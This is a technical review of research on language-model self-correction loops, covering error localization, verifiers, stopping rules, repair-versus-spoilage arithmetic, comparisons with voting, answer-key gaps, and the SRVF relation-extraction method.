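If a model could find its own first mistake, it could keep the steps before it and redo the rest. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested this ability on eight open models with between 3 and 120 billion parameters, using problems from mathematics, science and everyday knowledge. The model writes its solution one step at a time. If the answer key shows that the result is wrong, the model marks a step as the first faulty one. The system deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the remaining steps.

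Samanta and colleagues report a "self-correction lift" of 15–31%. For comparison, they joined the same solutions into continuous text and had the model quote the faulty passage instead of giving a step number. Numbered steps led to 34% more corrected solutions than continuous text. Both versions used the answer key and allowed retries, so neither advantage explains the difference.

An error's location matters because an error left in the text can make the next attempt go wrong. Restarting from an error-free beginning led to a correct answer 2.7 times as often as restarting from one that still contained a mistake. Some of that difference may arise because models find their errors more easily on problems they are better at solving. Also, the reference for where each error began was the combined judgement of three Claude models, and all three agreed in 68% of cases.

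An error may begin before the first step that looks wrong. Suppose a solution to the egg problem starts with "there are 12 eggs left in each box" and concludes that 36 are left. The first statement looks like a restatement of the problem, so a verifier might flag only the 36, and the model would then restart from a false premise.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRO, a method for tracing such errors back to their source. PRO checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it supports the next one. It then lists up to five suspect steps, rewrites each and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency.

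Wang, Yang and colleagues tested PRO, a method for locating errors in reasoning, with four language models as checkers. It identified the first error in 68% to 81% of flawed solutions to grade-school maths problems, but in only 27% to 42% of flawed medical solutions. A method that checks steps only in forward order trailed PRO by at most six percentage points on the maths problems and by 8 to 15 points on medical reasoning. However, PRO raised more false alarms on medical reasoning. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the checker, it wrongly reported errors in 51% of sound medical solutions, compared with 41% for the forward method. A loop using PRO would therefore send more sound reasoning back for revision. The study measured only how well PRO locates errors, so it is unclear whether its greater accuracy would lead to better revisions.

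### Proofs with a checker

Exact feedback is also possible for some reasoning tasks. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, recent models had to prove that two programs behave identically, while a proof verifier and a solver checked their work. The overall share of accepted proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7%, but gains varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 54.5% to 97.5%, GPT-6 Luna gained 33 points to reach 73.5%, and GLM-5.3 gained 26.5 points to reach 79.5%. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 40% to only about 50%.

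These gains overstate the effect of feedback because the assisted runs also had more attempts. The lower score in each pair comes from a single response. With assistance, a model could correct unreadable output up to three times, fill in parts of the argument it had left as assumptions, and revise the whole proof twice. The assisted score is for the best of up to three proofs. Three independent attempts, each with a 54.5% chance of success, would include an accepted proof up to 91% of the time without feedback. An unaided run with the same number of attempts would separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts, but the study did not include one.

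The chance of repair also depended on the kind of failure. The models repaired 79% of proofs with a rejected step, 74% of those the checker could not read, 57% of those with a false or unconfirmed claim, and 37% of those that proved something other than the required statement. Of the 303 successful repairs, 126 were of proofs the checker could not read, so a good part of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

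The assisted runs repaired 303 proofs, but the number accepted rose by only 233, from 564 to 797, so 70 proofs that were acceptable at first must have ended up rejected. This is probably because the models tried to prove assumptions that the solver would have accepted, and got those proofs wrong. Keeping every proof that was acceptable at the start would have brought the total to 867 out of 1,000, although more of those proofs would have relied on the solver to confirm their assumptions.

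### When to stop

A loop can stop when the verifier accepts an answer, when it reaches a fixed number of rounds, when the output stops changing, or when the model returns to an earlier output.

Stopping once an answer is accepted works well with a word counter or a proof checker, but less well when the model judges its own answers. Samanta and colleagues also tested that version, and found that over successive rounds the model flagged more of the wrong answers but recognised fewer of the right ones. This is probably because right answers that the model recognises leave the loop at once, so later rounds have more of the problems on which it misjudges right answers. The loop corrected 10.8% of initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of initially right ones wrong. At those rates, it would lower the accuracy of a model that already answered more than about 73% of questions correctly. Their system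 limits this damage by also stopping, and keeping the answer, when the model rejects an answer but can't find a faulty step.

A fixed limit on rounds caps computation, but the best number of rounds depends on the task and the model. SRVF's performance levelled off after three to four rounds, so Li and colleagues' limit of five had little effect on it. On compositional text tasks, no model gained more than four points after the fourth revision. On exact-length tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 29 points between the fourth and eighth revisions, overtaking GLM-5.2. Jiang, Liu and colleagues continued 144 failed runs to 32 revisions, but only 12 succeeded, ten of them from Llama 3.1 8B.

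Stopping when the output no longer changes would avoid many of those wasted rounds, but it misses cycles. Between 8% and 14% of the failed runs in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* ended by repeating a sequence of two to four drafts. In SRVF, the label for the eggs sentence could go from Content-Container to Entity-Destination and back again. Comparing each output with all the earlier ones would detect such cycles.

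If a model repeats an output that an exact checker has rejected, the output is still wrong, and the loop should stop or try something different. But when the verifier is fallible, a label that the model repeats despite new demonstrations may be correct and the earlier rejection mistaken.

A loop that stops without an accepted answer must still return one of its attempts, and asking a model to pick the best one is risky. Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined 205 planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed with feedback but not without it. When a stronger Gemini model compared the revisions made with and without feedback, it preferred the one with the error fixed only 54.6% of the time.

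## What counts as a correction gain

Each round of a correction loop fixes some wrong answers and makes some right ones wrong, so accuracy rises only if the fixes outnumber the new errors. The balance depends partly on how accurate the model's first answers are, because a model that is usually right has few errors to fix and many right answers that could become wrong.

### Accuracy after one round

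Let A be the accuracy of the first answers. The verifier flags a share d of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones. When the model revises a flagged answer, r is the chance that it repairs a wrong one and b is the chance that it spoils a right one. The accuracy after the round is

A′ = A − A·f·b + (1 − A)·d·r

Suppose a verifier flags 70% of wrong answers (d = 0.7) and 20% of right ones (f = 0.2), and revision corrects 40% of the flagged wrong answers (r = 0.4) but spoils 30% of the flagged right ones (b = 0.3). If the model initially gets 60 of 100 questions right, the verifier flags 12 right answers and 28 wrong ones. On average, revision spoils 3.6 of those right answers and corrects 11.2 of the wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 60% to 67.6%.

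If the model starts at 90%, the same loop does harm. Revision spoils 5.4 right answers and repairs only 2.8 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 87.4%. The break-even point is

A* = d·r / (d·r + f·b) = 0.28 / 0.34 = 82.4%

At 90% accuracy, there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so to break even the loop would have to be nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Here it is only 4.7 times as likely.

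*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives the same relation in terms of error rates and uses it to explain why correction slightly harmed leading models on physical constants, where they already made few mistakes. Because d and r are multiplied, a better verifier also helps little when the model cannot repair the errors found. If a model never learned an obscure chemical fact, flagging its answer will not help unless the feedback supplies the fact.

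### What happens over several rounds

The accuracy after each round becomes the A of the next. If the four rates stay constant, accuracy therefore approaches the break-even point of 82.4% from any starting level. The model that started at 60% rises to 67.6%, 72.6% and 75.9%, with each round closing about a third of the remaining gap. The model that started at 90% falls to 87.4%, 85.7% and 84.6%.

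Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this curve from the chance that a right answer stays right (0.94 in the example) and the chance that a wrong one becomes right (0.28). The split into these two rates comes from the group's earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). In the 2025 paper, they measured both rates in a single round of intrinsic self-correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models and eight datasets. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy, as the formula implies. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates and notes that another group independently built a similar model of repeated revision.

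The forecast is weak because it assumes that the rates stay constant. Suppose the model can never repair half of its 40 wrong answers and has a 56% chance of repairing each of the others. The average is still 28%, so the first round would repair 11.2 errors, as before. But the second round would repair only 4.9 of the remaining 28.8, instead of the 8.1 expected at a constant rate. When the easy repairs come first, a forecast based on the first round is too optimistic.

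A stronger model has fewer errors to repair, and it may also repair a smaller share of them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round, while GPT-3.5's kept rising and reached 68% by the third. The paper's explanation is that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. A model can often fix a slip by checking its work, but a misunderstood problem needs a new approach.

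### Repaired and spoiled answers in recent tests

Several recent studies count wrong answers that become right separately from right answers that become wrong, because the net change in accuracy combines the two. Stav and colleagues report each as a share of all questions. On SAT problems, Mistral Large corrected its answers to 32.5% of questions and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 2.1%. On BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

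Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted them for 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks: GSM8K, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about whether correlations support a causal claim (Corr2Cause). *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) counted them for a version of Self-Refine on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

The share of all questions where correction repairs or spoils an answer depends on how many first answers were right. The table therefore gives repairs as a share of wrong first answers and spoiled answers as a share of right first answers, along with the break-even point calculated from these two rates.

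| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 89% | +30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34% | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE multiple choice | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 14% | +2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 65% | +25.5 |
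| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Self-Refine, HumanEval | 95.1% | 50% | 33% | 60% | −28.6 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a far smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 points and the larger one lost 1.1, because the larger model started with only 349 wrong answers and 2,921 right ones.

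Accuracy can also rise with little real correction. On the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 11% of the time at first. Its second pass changed about three-quarters of those right answers to wrong ones, but accuracy still rose to 13.5%. The revised answer was right 23% of the time when the first answer was right and 12% of the time when it was wrong, so the second pass was not far from a fresh guess.

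None of the five models spoiled more than 2.1% of all answers on SAT, where solutions are easy to check. Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how verifiable each BBEH sub-task is, and the ratings had a 0.65 correlation with the average gain from revision.

### Deciding whether to revise at all

In Zhang's tests, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. In a test of 11 models on BoolQ, all five wordings of the revision request lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch changed more additional answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

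One remedy is a gate, a small classifier that determines from the first answer whether to request a revision. Zhang's gates use signs such as the model's confidence and whether the answer has the right format. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gated version reached 86.0%. But on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised another Qwen model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and its gate prevented the entire gain.

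The median gain over the first answers was only 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.1 on GSM8K and 0.3 on Corr2Cause. Even these figures may be overestimates, because Zhang could not confirm that every gate was tested on questions separate from those used to tune it.

A confidence gate can make a method score well without correcting any answers. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, the second version of Self-Refine used a gate that skipped revision on 163 of 164 HumanEval problems and left the remaining answer unchanged. Accuracy therefore stayed at the original 95.1%, far above the ungated version's 66.5%. On GSM8K, the ungated version repaired five answers and spoiled one, so a gate that skipped nearly every revision would have removed this small gain.

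### What a fair comparison requires

An improvement from the first answer to the last does not by itself show that correction works, because the first answer may have been needlessly poor or a simpler method might have gained as much. Huang and colleagues raised these objections in 2023, and Kamoi and colleagues turned them into a checklist in 2024.

The most basic condition is that the loop does not consult the correct answers, even to decide when to stop. In the formula, a loop that stops when its answer matches the answer key flags every wrong answer and no right ones. With r still at 0.4, the model that started at 90% would rise to 94% after one round instead of falling to 87.4%, and would approach 100% with more rounds. Huang and colleagues measured a similar reversal with GPT-4 on GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% when the answer key controlled stopping, but without the key it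 fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.

The first attempt also needs a prompt as good as the revision's. Self-Refine reported a rise from 44.0% to 67.0% on CommonGen-Hard, a task of writing text that includes given words. Huang and colleagues noticed that the feedback prompt gave more information about the task than the first prompt. When they moved that information into the first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8%, and Self-Refine's correction then lowered it to 75.1%. Kamoi and colleagues found that Self-Refine's first prompts for some other tasks contained wrongly labelled examples.

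Weak first attempts are still a problem. In Zhang's study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.7% on GSM8K before revision. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) measured 88.7% for the same model with a single attempt at each of 150 sampled GSM8K questions. One of Zhang's GSM8K runs, with a different model, limited answers to 256 tokens, while the solutions in Mirzaei's test averaged 291. If other runs had similar limits, many first answers may have been cut short. The 25.5-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 17.4%, is therefore weak evidence that revision would help a properly prompted model.

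The generation and correction stages should have the same access to labels and outside information. Kamoi and colleagues object to studies that search the web only when checking an answer, since the model could have used the search results to write it. They make an exception for code interpreters, which have nothing to run until the model has written some code. Likewise, if researchers use 500 labelled examples to train a verifier, the system without a verifier should also be able to use them, as demonstrations or for fine-tuning.

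These requirements apply to the claim that a loop improves a model's best first attempt. If the claim is only that the loop's final answers are better than those of other methods, Kamoi and colleagues accept a weak first attempt, but they require the other methods to be strong and to have a comparable amount of computation.

### The same budget spent on more attempts

Self-Refine with three rounds calls the model seven times. Seven independent attempts and a vote would use about as much compute, so a fair test compares the accuracy of the two. Mirzaei made this comparison for seven methods, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Mirzaei measured each method's compute by the number of tokens it generated, including all critiques and reflections. Mirzaei also generated 16 independent solutions to every question and drew smaller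 sets from them to find how accurate voting would be with the same number of tokens as each method.

| Model size and benchmark | Single attempt | Self-Refine | Voting at Self-Refine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
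| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Self-Refine generated about five to six times as many tokens as a single attempt, yet it scored exactly the same as the single attempt in five of the six settings. Rewriting probably changed very few final answers. Across all methods and settings, Mirzaei made 36 comparisons with voting. The method tested was never reliably better than voting and was reliably worse in ten comparisons, although only two of those remained significant after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons.

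In another experiment, Mirzaei had each model pick the best of eight of its own solutions, then compared its choice with the most common answer among the same eight. The most common answer was right more often in all six settings. Its lead was 5.3 to 17.3 points for the two smaller models but only 1.3 to 2.0 points for the largest, too little to rule out chance. The largest model did better mainly because it chose the most common answer more often. When a model's choice differed from the most common answer and one of them was right, the model was right in at most a third of cases.

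Mirzaei also tested Reflexion, a method in which the model retries only if it labels its answer wrong. The smallest model labeled all its answers correct and never retried. Reflexion's score looked good for the compute it used only because the method had been reduced to a single attempt. As with the gate on HumanEval, readers could easily mistake this for successful correction unless researchers report how often a loop revises its answers.

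These models were small and well behind current ones. Mathematics also suits voting because answers can be compared exactly, whereas eight different essays would have no majority. Mirzaei's limit of 1,024 tokens per response also favoured voting on MATH-500, since a vote can still give the right answer when a few solutions are unfinished, but a method that relies on one final response fails if that response is cut off. On the 109 questions that every method finished with the 7B model, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

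Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion with larger models. They compared three, six or nine independent attempts with the same number of successive attempts, each building on the previous one. Across five open models with at least 20 billion parameters, successive attempts scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six successive attempts and 30.0% with a vote over six independent ones.

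Much of this gap may come from the limit on length. Each attempt could use up to 4,096 tokens, and hard competition problems can need more. An independent attempt that reaches the limit is lost, but a successive attempt can continue the earlier work, so six successive attempts amount to one solution of up to 24,576 tokens. This helps when a system has such a limit, but it shows the benefit of longer reasoning more than the benefit of finding and repairing mistakes. A fairer test of correction would give each independent attempt enough tokens to finish.

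Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, explain why such limits matter. If a model has a fixed window of W tokens for reading and writing, a fresh attempt leaves W − q − c tokens for reasoning, where q is the length of the question and c is a small overhead. A revision leaves W − q − c − m, because the model must also read its draft of m tokens. With a window of 2,000 tokens, a 200-token question, an overhead of 50 and a 600-token draft, the room for reasoning falls from 1,750 tokens to 1,150. Self-refinement loses this room in every round and does not get the benefit of a vote.

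Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory mainly on debates, in which copies of a model read one another's answers. Voting without discussion did at least as well in 93% of 980 matched settings. The gap was largest when the context window was small and almost disappeared when it was large. Leading models now have very large windows, so the argument based on limited room is weaker for them, though reading the answers still takes compute.

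The result can depend on whether researchers count the tokens a verifier reads as well as those it generates. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a verifier that generates about 44,800 tokens per problem and reads about 71,600. It uses as many tokens as eight attempts by the model that solves the problems if only generated tokens are counted, and as many as 19 attempts if both are counted. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers the verifier certified were right (88%), slightly better than the 29 of 35 (83%) when eight attempts all had to agree. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance.

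Loops can save computation by stopping early on easy problems. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide whether to continue. On most of its benchmarks it matched or beat a vote over 20 attempts with between half and a twelfth of the tokens. On HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 11.7 points higher with DeepSeek-8B with almost the same number of tokens.

The dispute over intrinsic self-correction is partly about what to compare it with. Stav and colleagues compared the second pass with the first, but not with voting or sampling. On SAT problems, generating several solutions and keeping one that satisfies the formula would be a strong baseline.

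### When the answer key is wrong

Even a fair comparison can mislead if the answer key has gaps. This is a particular risk in document-level relation extraction, where the system has to find every relation among the entities in a document, and annotators easily miss some. Sun (2026), in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, tested correction loops on 998 documents from DocRED, a benchmark known to omit many true relations. Sun scored the same GPT-5.2 outputs against both the original annotations and Re-DocRED, a later revision of them.

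When the answer key is incomplete, deleting a correct relation can raise the score. Suppose a text states six relations, including that Ben is Ana's spouse, but the key omits that one. A model finds five of the six, including the one about Ben, and adds a false one. Against the incomplete key, it has four true positives, two false positives and one false negative, for a micro-F1 of 72.7%. If a second pass deletes the relation about Ben, the score rises to 80.0%. Against a complete key, the same deletion lowers the score from 83.3% to 72.7%.

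In Sun's experiment, Self-Refine deleted 6,942 relations, of which 14% were true under DocRED's labels and 31% under the revised labels in Re-DocRED. Over the loop, micro-F1 rose by 0.027 when scored against DocRED but fell by 0.017 when scored against Re-DocRED.

Sun's own system, CONSISTRE, gives more specific feedback. A program checks the extracted relations against logical rules (for example, marriage holds in both directions) and reports each missing relation to the model. This version ranked fifth of eight under DocRED and first under Re-DocRED.

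| Method | Micro-F1, DocRED | Micro-F1, Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 0.329 | 0.272 |
| Reflexion | 0.327 | 0.277 |
| Single pass | 0.298 | 0.286 |
| Feedback from rules | 0.294 | 0.296 |

The 0.010 lead over a single pass under the revised key was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is safer to conclude only that Self-Refine and Reflexion lost their advantage. Re-DocRED also changed some of the entities, which may explain part of the reversal. Sun's rules could derive only 6.8% of the relations Re-DocRED added, so the revision did more than apply those rules to the key.

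Almost half of Self-Refine's apparent gain on DocRED came from changes to entity names rather than relations. The second pass reduced the number of names that the scoring program could not match, from 1,629 to 575. Better format instructions in the first prompt might have achieved the same reduction. Huang and colleagues had found the same problem with CommonGen-Hard.

Training can also produce gains that depend on gaps in the answer key. When Sun trained a smaller model with rewards based partly on the DocRED key, micro-F1 rose by 0.025, but the gain disappeared when the model was scored against Re-DocRED. The model had learned to name fewer relations, and about a fifth of those it dropped were true but missing from the original key.

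Before running any model, Sun counts the relations that the rules imply but the key omits. DocRED omits 1.71 of these per 100 listed relations, and Re-DocRED omits 0.26. The count excludes missing relations that the rules don't imply, so a key with a low count may still be incomplete.

On DWIE, a benchmark of 200 test documents whose answer key follows its rules closely, the best loop combined feedback from the rules with written reasoning and reached a micro-F1 of 0.692, compared with 0.647 for Self-Refine. A simpler procedure scored 0.710 at 3.6 times lower cost. In this procedure, a program added whatever the rules implied to the model's first output, without calling the model again. It beat the best loop in all three runs, although this difference too fell short of significance after statistical correction (p = 0.037).

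The rules for DWIE came from the people who built the benchmark, so the program agrees unusually well with the answer key. Many tasks have no such rules. Where they exist, the program can fix a violation itself, and sending it back to the model only adds a chance that the model will ignore it or change something else.

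## What the loop gained in relation extraction

Li and colleagues ran their main experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat on SemEval, TACRED and Re-TACRED. For each dataset they used four sizes of labelled pool, from 5 to 50 sentences per relation. In each of these 12 settings, they chose the starting demonstrations in three ways: at random, by similarity of meaning (using SimCSE), and with the task-trained encoder.

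The table compares SRVF with three methods borrowed from other tasks: a single round of Self-Refine, a vote over five answers (Self-Consistency) and GRACE. Because a rationale for a relation has only one step, GRACE's verifier here picks the best of five complete rationales. Scores are micro-F1 averaged over the 12 settings.

| Method | Random demonstrations | Similar meaning | Task-trained encoder |
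|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.60 | 43.36 | 48.41 |
| Self-Refine | 31.05 | 42.85 | 47.91 |
| Self-Consistency | 32.40 | 43.86 | 48.91 |
| GRACE | 33.91 | 43.86 | 48.65 |
| SRVF | 42.25 | 49.85 | 51.65 |

SRVF had the highest score in all 36 combinations of setting and starting point. Self-Refine did worse on average than no correction, whatever the starting point.

SRVF added less when the first prompt was better. Its gain was 10.65 points with random demonstrations, 6.49 with demonstrations of similar meaning and 3.24 with those selected by the task-trained encoder. Choosing good demonstrations at the start also helped more than correcting the answers afterwards. The model scored 43.36 with demonstrations of similar meaning and no loop, but 42.25 with random demonstrations and the whole loop.

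The methods differ in how many of the labelled sentences they use, which explains much of this pattern. A random prompt for SemEval holds ten demonstrations whether the pool has 50 sentences or 500, so a larger pool hardly helps. The uncorrected score was 48.40 with 5 sentences per relation and 49.31 with 50. SRVF's supervisor trains on the whole pool, and SRVF's lead over the random prompt grew from 6.49 points to 21.96 with the larger pool. The task-trained encoder also learns from the whole pool, and with 50 sentences per relation it brought the uncorrected model to 77.32, higher than SRVF from a random start (71.27) or a SimCSE start (76.32). The loop then added 2.76 points.

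Kamoi and colleagues ask for equal access to labels, and only the task-trained starting point comes close to that, so 3.24 points is the fairest estimate of what the loop itself added. The gain was between 2.13 and 4.57 points in all 12 settings. This consistency is reassuring because the tables give no standard deviations, and few-shot scores can depend heavily on which sentences are in the pool.

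### Where the points come from

Li and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of SRVF one at a time, using 5 and 10 sentences per relation and averaging the results over the three starting points. Their table doesn't include the uncorrected model, which averaged 39.01 on the same settings in the main results.

| Version | Micro-F1 | Difference from no correction |
|---|---|---|
| Full SRVF | 44.34 | +5.33 |
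| Supervisor trained as an ordinary classifier | 43.88 | +4.87 |
| Biased rationales from random sampling, not misleading demonstrations | 42.39 | +3.38 |
| Retries reuse the first demonstrations | 41.89 | +2.88 |
| No retry: copy the label of the top retrieved sentence | 40.79 | +1.78 |
| "Unbiased" rationales collected without the label | 36.77 | −2.24 |

Label guidance matters most. Without it, the loop did worse than no loop, as it also did when the supervisor was trained at a very low temperature. The drop was largest on Re-TACRED, where the 5-shot score fell from 32.97 for the uncorrected model to 24.44. A model that explains a sentence without knowing its label will often justify a wrong label, so the supervisor's examples of sound reasoning probably included many mistakes. Because the demonstrations contain the same rationales, the experiment can't separate the effect of bad verdicts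 from that of bad examples in the prompt.

Retries that reused the old demonstrations still achieved more than half of the full gain, although Li and colleagues argued against keeping them. They sampled at a temperature of 1, so retrying the same prompt can produce a different answer, and the supervisor then decides whether to keep it. This makes retrying a form of selection by a trained verifier. The new demonstrations added another 2.45 points.

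GRACE also selects with a trained verifier, but in these settings it averaged 39.66, only 0.65 above the average without correction. SRVF's supervisor therefore seems to evaluate these rationales much better than the adapted GRACE verifier does. The comparison isn't exact, because the baselines sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and so had less varied answers to choose from.

The system achieved a third of the gain without calling the language model a second time. In that version, it takes the label of the stored mistake most similar to the rejected rationale. On SemEval, this version scored 52.27 with 5 sentences per relation, below the uncorrected 54.80. With 10 sentences, it scored 62.09, within 1.52 points of the full method. The nearest stored mistake is more likely to be of the right kind when more mistakes are stored.

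Contrastive training, the most elaborate part of the method, added only 0.46 points on average. It scored 0.76 to 1.08 points higher than the ordinary classifier in five of the six settings and 1.69 points lower on 10-shot Re-TACRED. The five consistent gains suggest a small real benefit, but most of SRVF's improvement doesn't depend on it.

### Verdicts and running time

The paper doesn't report how often the supervisor raised false alarms or missed errors, or how many answers the loop corrected and how many it made wrong. The error matrix shows only that some specific confusions became less common, such as the 250 fewer eggs-and-box mistakes out of 687. It is therefore unclear whether a better supervisor or a better response to its verdicts would raise the score more.

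The running time gives a rough estimate of how often the supervisor rejected an answer. If a retry takes as long as a first attempt, the rise from 0.31 to 0.40 seconds per SemEval sentence amounts to about 29 retries per 100 sentences. A sentence can be retried several times, so the supervisor would have rejected at most about 29 first answers in 100. The uncorrected model was probably wrong more often than that, since its micro-F1 was about 55 in the 5-shot setting, so the supervisor seems to have let many wrong answers through. Retry prompts hold fewer demonstrations and may run faster than first attempts, so the true number of retries may be somewhat higher.

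SRVF stays fast because it checks each answer before retrying. Self-Consistency and GRACE generate five answers for every sentence, including the easy ones, and both took much longer than SRVF. Self-Refine also took longer to run than SRVF, even when SRVF's time includes collecting the rationales and training the supervisor. Only plain in-context learning was faster than SRVF.

### Larger, smaller and fine-tuned models

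The next table gives results for five models with the task-trained encoder, averaged over the 5-shot and 10-shot settings of the three benchmarks.

| Model | No correction | SRVF | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 44.05 | 47.47 | 3.42 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 46.97 | 48.20 | 1.23 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50.58 | 53.26 | 2.68 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 54.47 | 56.94 | 2.47 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.69 | 51.60 | 2.91 |

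Every model improved with the loop, and in both Llama families the larger model gained less. Changing the model made about as much difference to the score as adding the loop, or more. Llama-3-8B without correction scored three points higher than Llama-2-7b with it, though the two are close in size.

After a conference reviewer asked for the main comparison to be repeated with a stronger model, Li and colleagues had time to run Llama-3-70B on 5-shot SemEval. SRVF raised its score by 6.65 points with random demonstrations, 4.47 with SimCSE and 3.47 with the task-trained encoder, so the gain again shrank as the initial prompt improved. Self-Refine did not harm this model's performance, but it changed the score by less than 0.2 points with any of the three initial prompts.

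Another reviewer asked about models with fewer than seven billion parameters, and the reply gives 5-shot scores averaged over the three starting points. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, nearly doubled its score on Re-TACRED, from 15.33 to 29.03, but gained only 1.27 points on SemEval. Models with one and 1.5 billion parameters showed the same contrast. Two models with three billion parameters gained about five points on SemEval, so very small models may be unable to make much use of the new demonstrations on that benchmark. Their large gains on Re-TACRED are harder to explain.

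A fine-tuned small model is another alternative to the loop. KnowPrompt, a 2022 method for relation extraction with few examples, averaged 45.67 on the six settings. SRVF with Llama-2-7b averaged 1.80 points more, but the results were clearly split across the settings.

| Method | SemEval, 5 / 10 shots | TACRED, 5 / 10 shots | Re-TACRED, 5 / 10 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowPrompt | 53.92 / 56.42 | 27.86 / 30.34 | 50.08 / 55.41 |
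| Llama-2-7b with SRVF | 62.12 / 67.03 | 30.50 / 30.92 | 46.13 / 48.09 |

KnowPrompt did better on Re-TACRED, by 3.95 and 7.32 points. In the 10-shot setting there, it also beat the corrected versions of Llama-2-70b, GPT-3.5 and, narrowly, Llama-3-8B. Only Llama-3-70B scored higher. Small trained models have remained competitive since then. *LLMs Underperform Graph-Based Parsers on Supervised Relation Extraction for Complex Graphs* (Gajo, Rosati and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with a much smaller parser on six datasets and found that the language models did worse on texts with a very complex linguistic structure.

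Fine-tuning a small model does not always work well, though. R-BERT, which fine-tunes BERT to classify relations, averaged only 31.29 on the same six settings. This low score is also some evidence that SRVF does more than pass on answers a BERT model could have given by itself.

### Whole documents and events

Document-level extraction is harder, because the system also has to find which entities are related, and DocRED has 96 relations to choose from. Li and colleagues had Llama-3-8B first list the pairs that might be related, then label each pair and explain the label. The supervisor judges each relation separately. Accepted relations go into the final answer, and rejected ones determine the demonstration for the next round, in which the model extracts from the whole document again.

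SRVF raised the average micro-F1 across DocRED and Re-DocRED from 7.90 to 16.09 with random demonstrations, from 14.14 to 18.80 with SimCSE, and from 18.20 to 20.82 with a document-level method that already combines the results of several prompts. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, because SRVF's answer includes every relation the supervisor accepted in any of five rounds, while the random and SimCSE baselines extract only once. The gain was smallest with the document-level method, whose baseline also pools several extractions, which fits this explanation.

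*Re2-DocRED* (Heng, Tong and Wong, 2026) reports that the answer keys for both benchmarks still omit many true relations, so the scores could also understate what SRVF found.

In a preliminary study, Li and colleagues applied the loop to event detection, where the system finds the word that signals an event and names the event's type. In "gave birth", for example, the word "birth" signals the type Life:Be-Born. On ACE05, a benchmark with 33 event types, Llama-2-7b's average score rose from 13.53 to 21.08 with random demonstrations, from 18.78 to 26.88 with SimCSE and from 17.02 to 22.90 with the task-trained encoder. SimCSE had both the highest uncorrected score and the largest improvement, so a better first prompt did not mean a smaller gain. All the scores are low, however, which left plenty of room for improvement.

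### How far to trust the comparison

AAAI accepted the paper for an oral presentation. The four reviewers rated it 6, 7, 7 and 8, and both who gave it a 7 called their assessment an educated guess. Besides asking for tests of other models, the reviewers questioned the extra computation and the thin description of the baselines. One noticed that the ablation table had the wrong score in bold for 10-shot Re-TACRED. Li and colleagues agreed to correct the bolding and planned to add more detail on the baselines to the final version.

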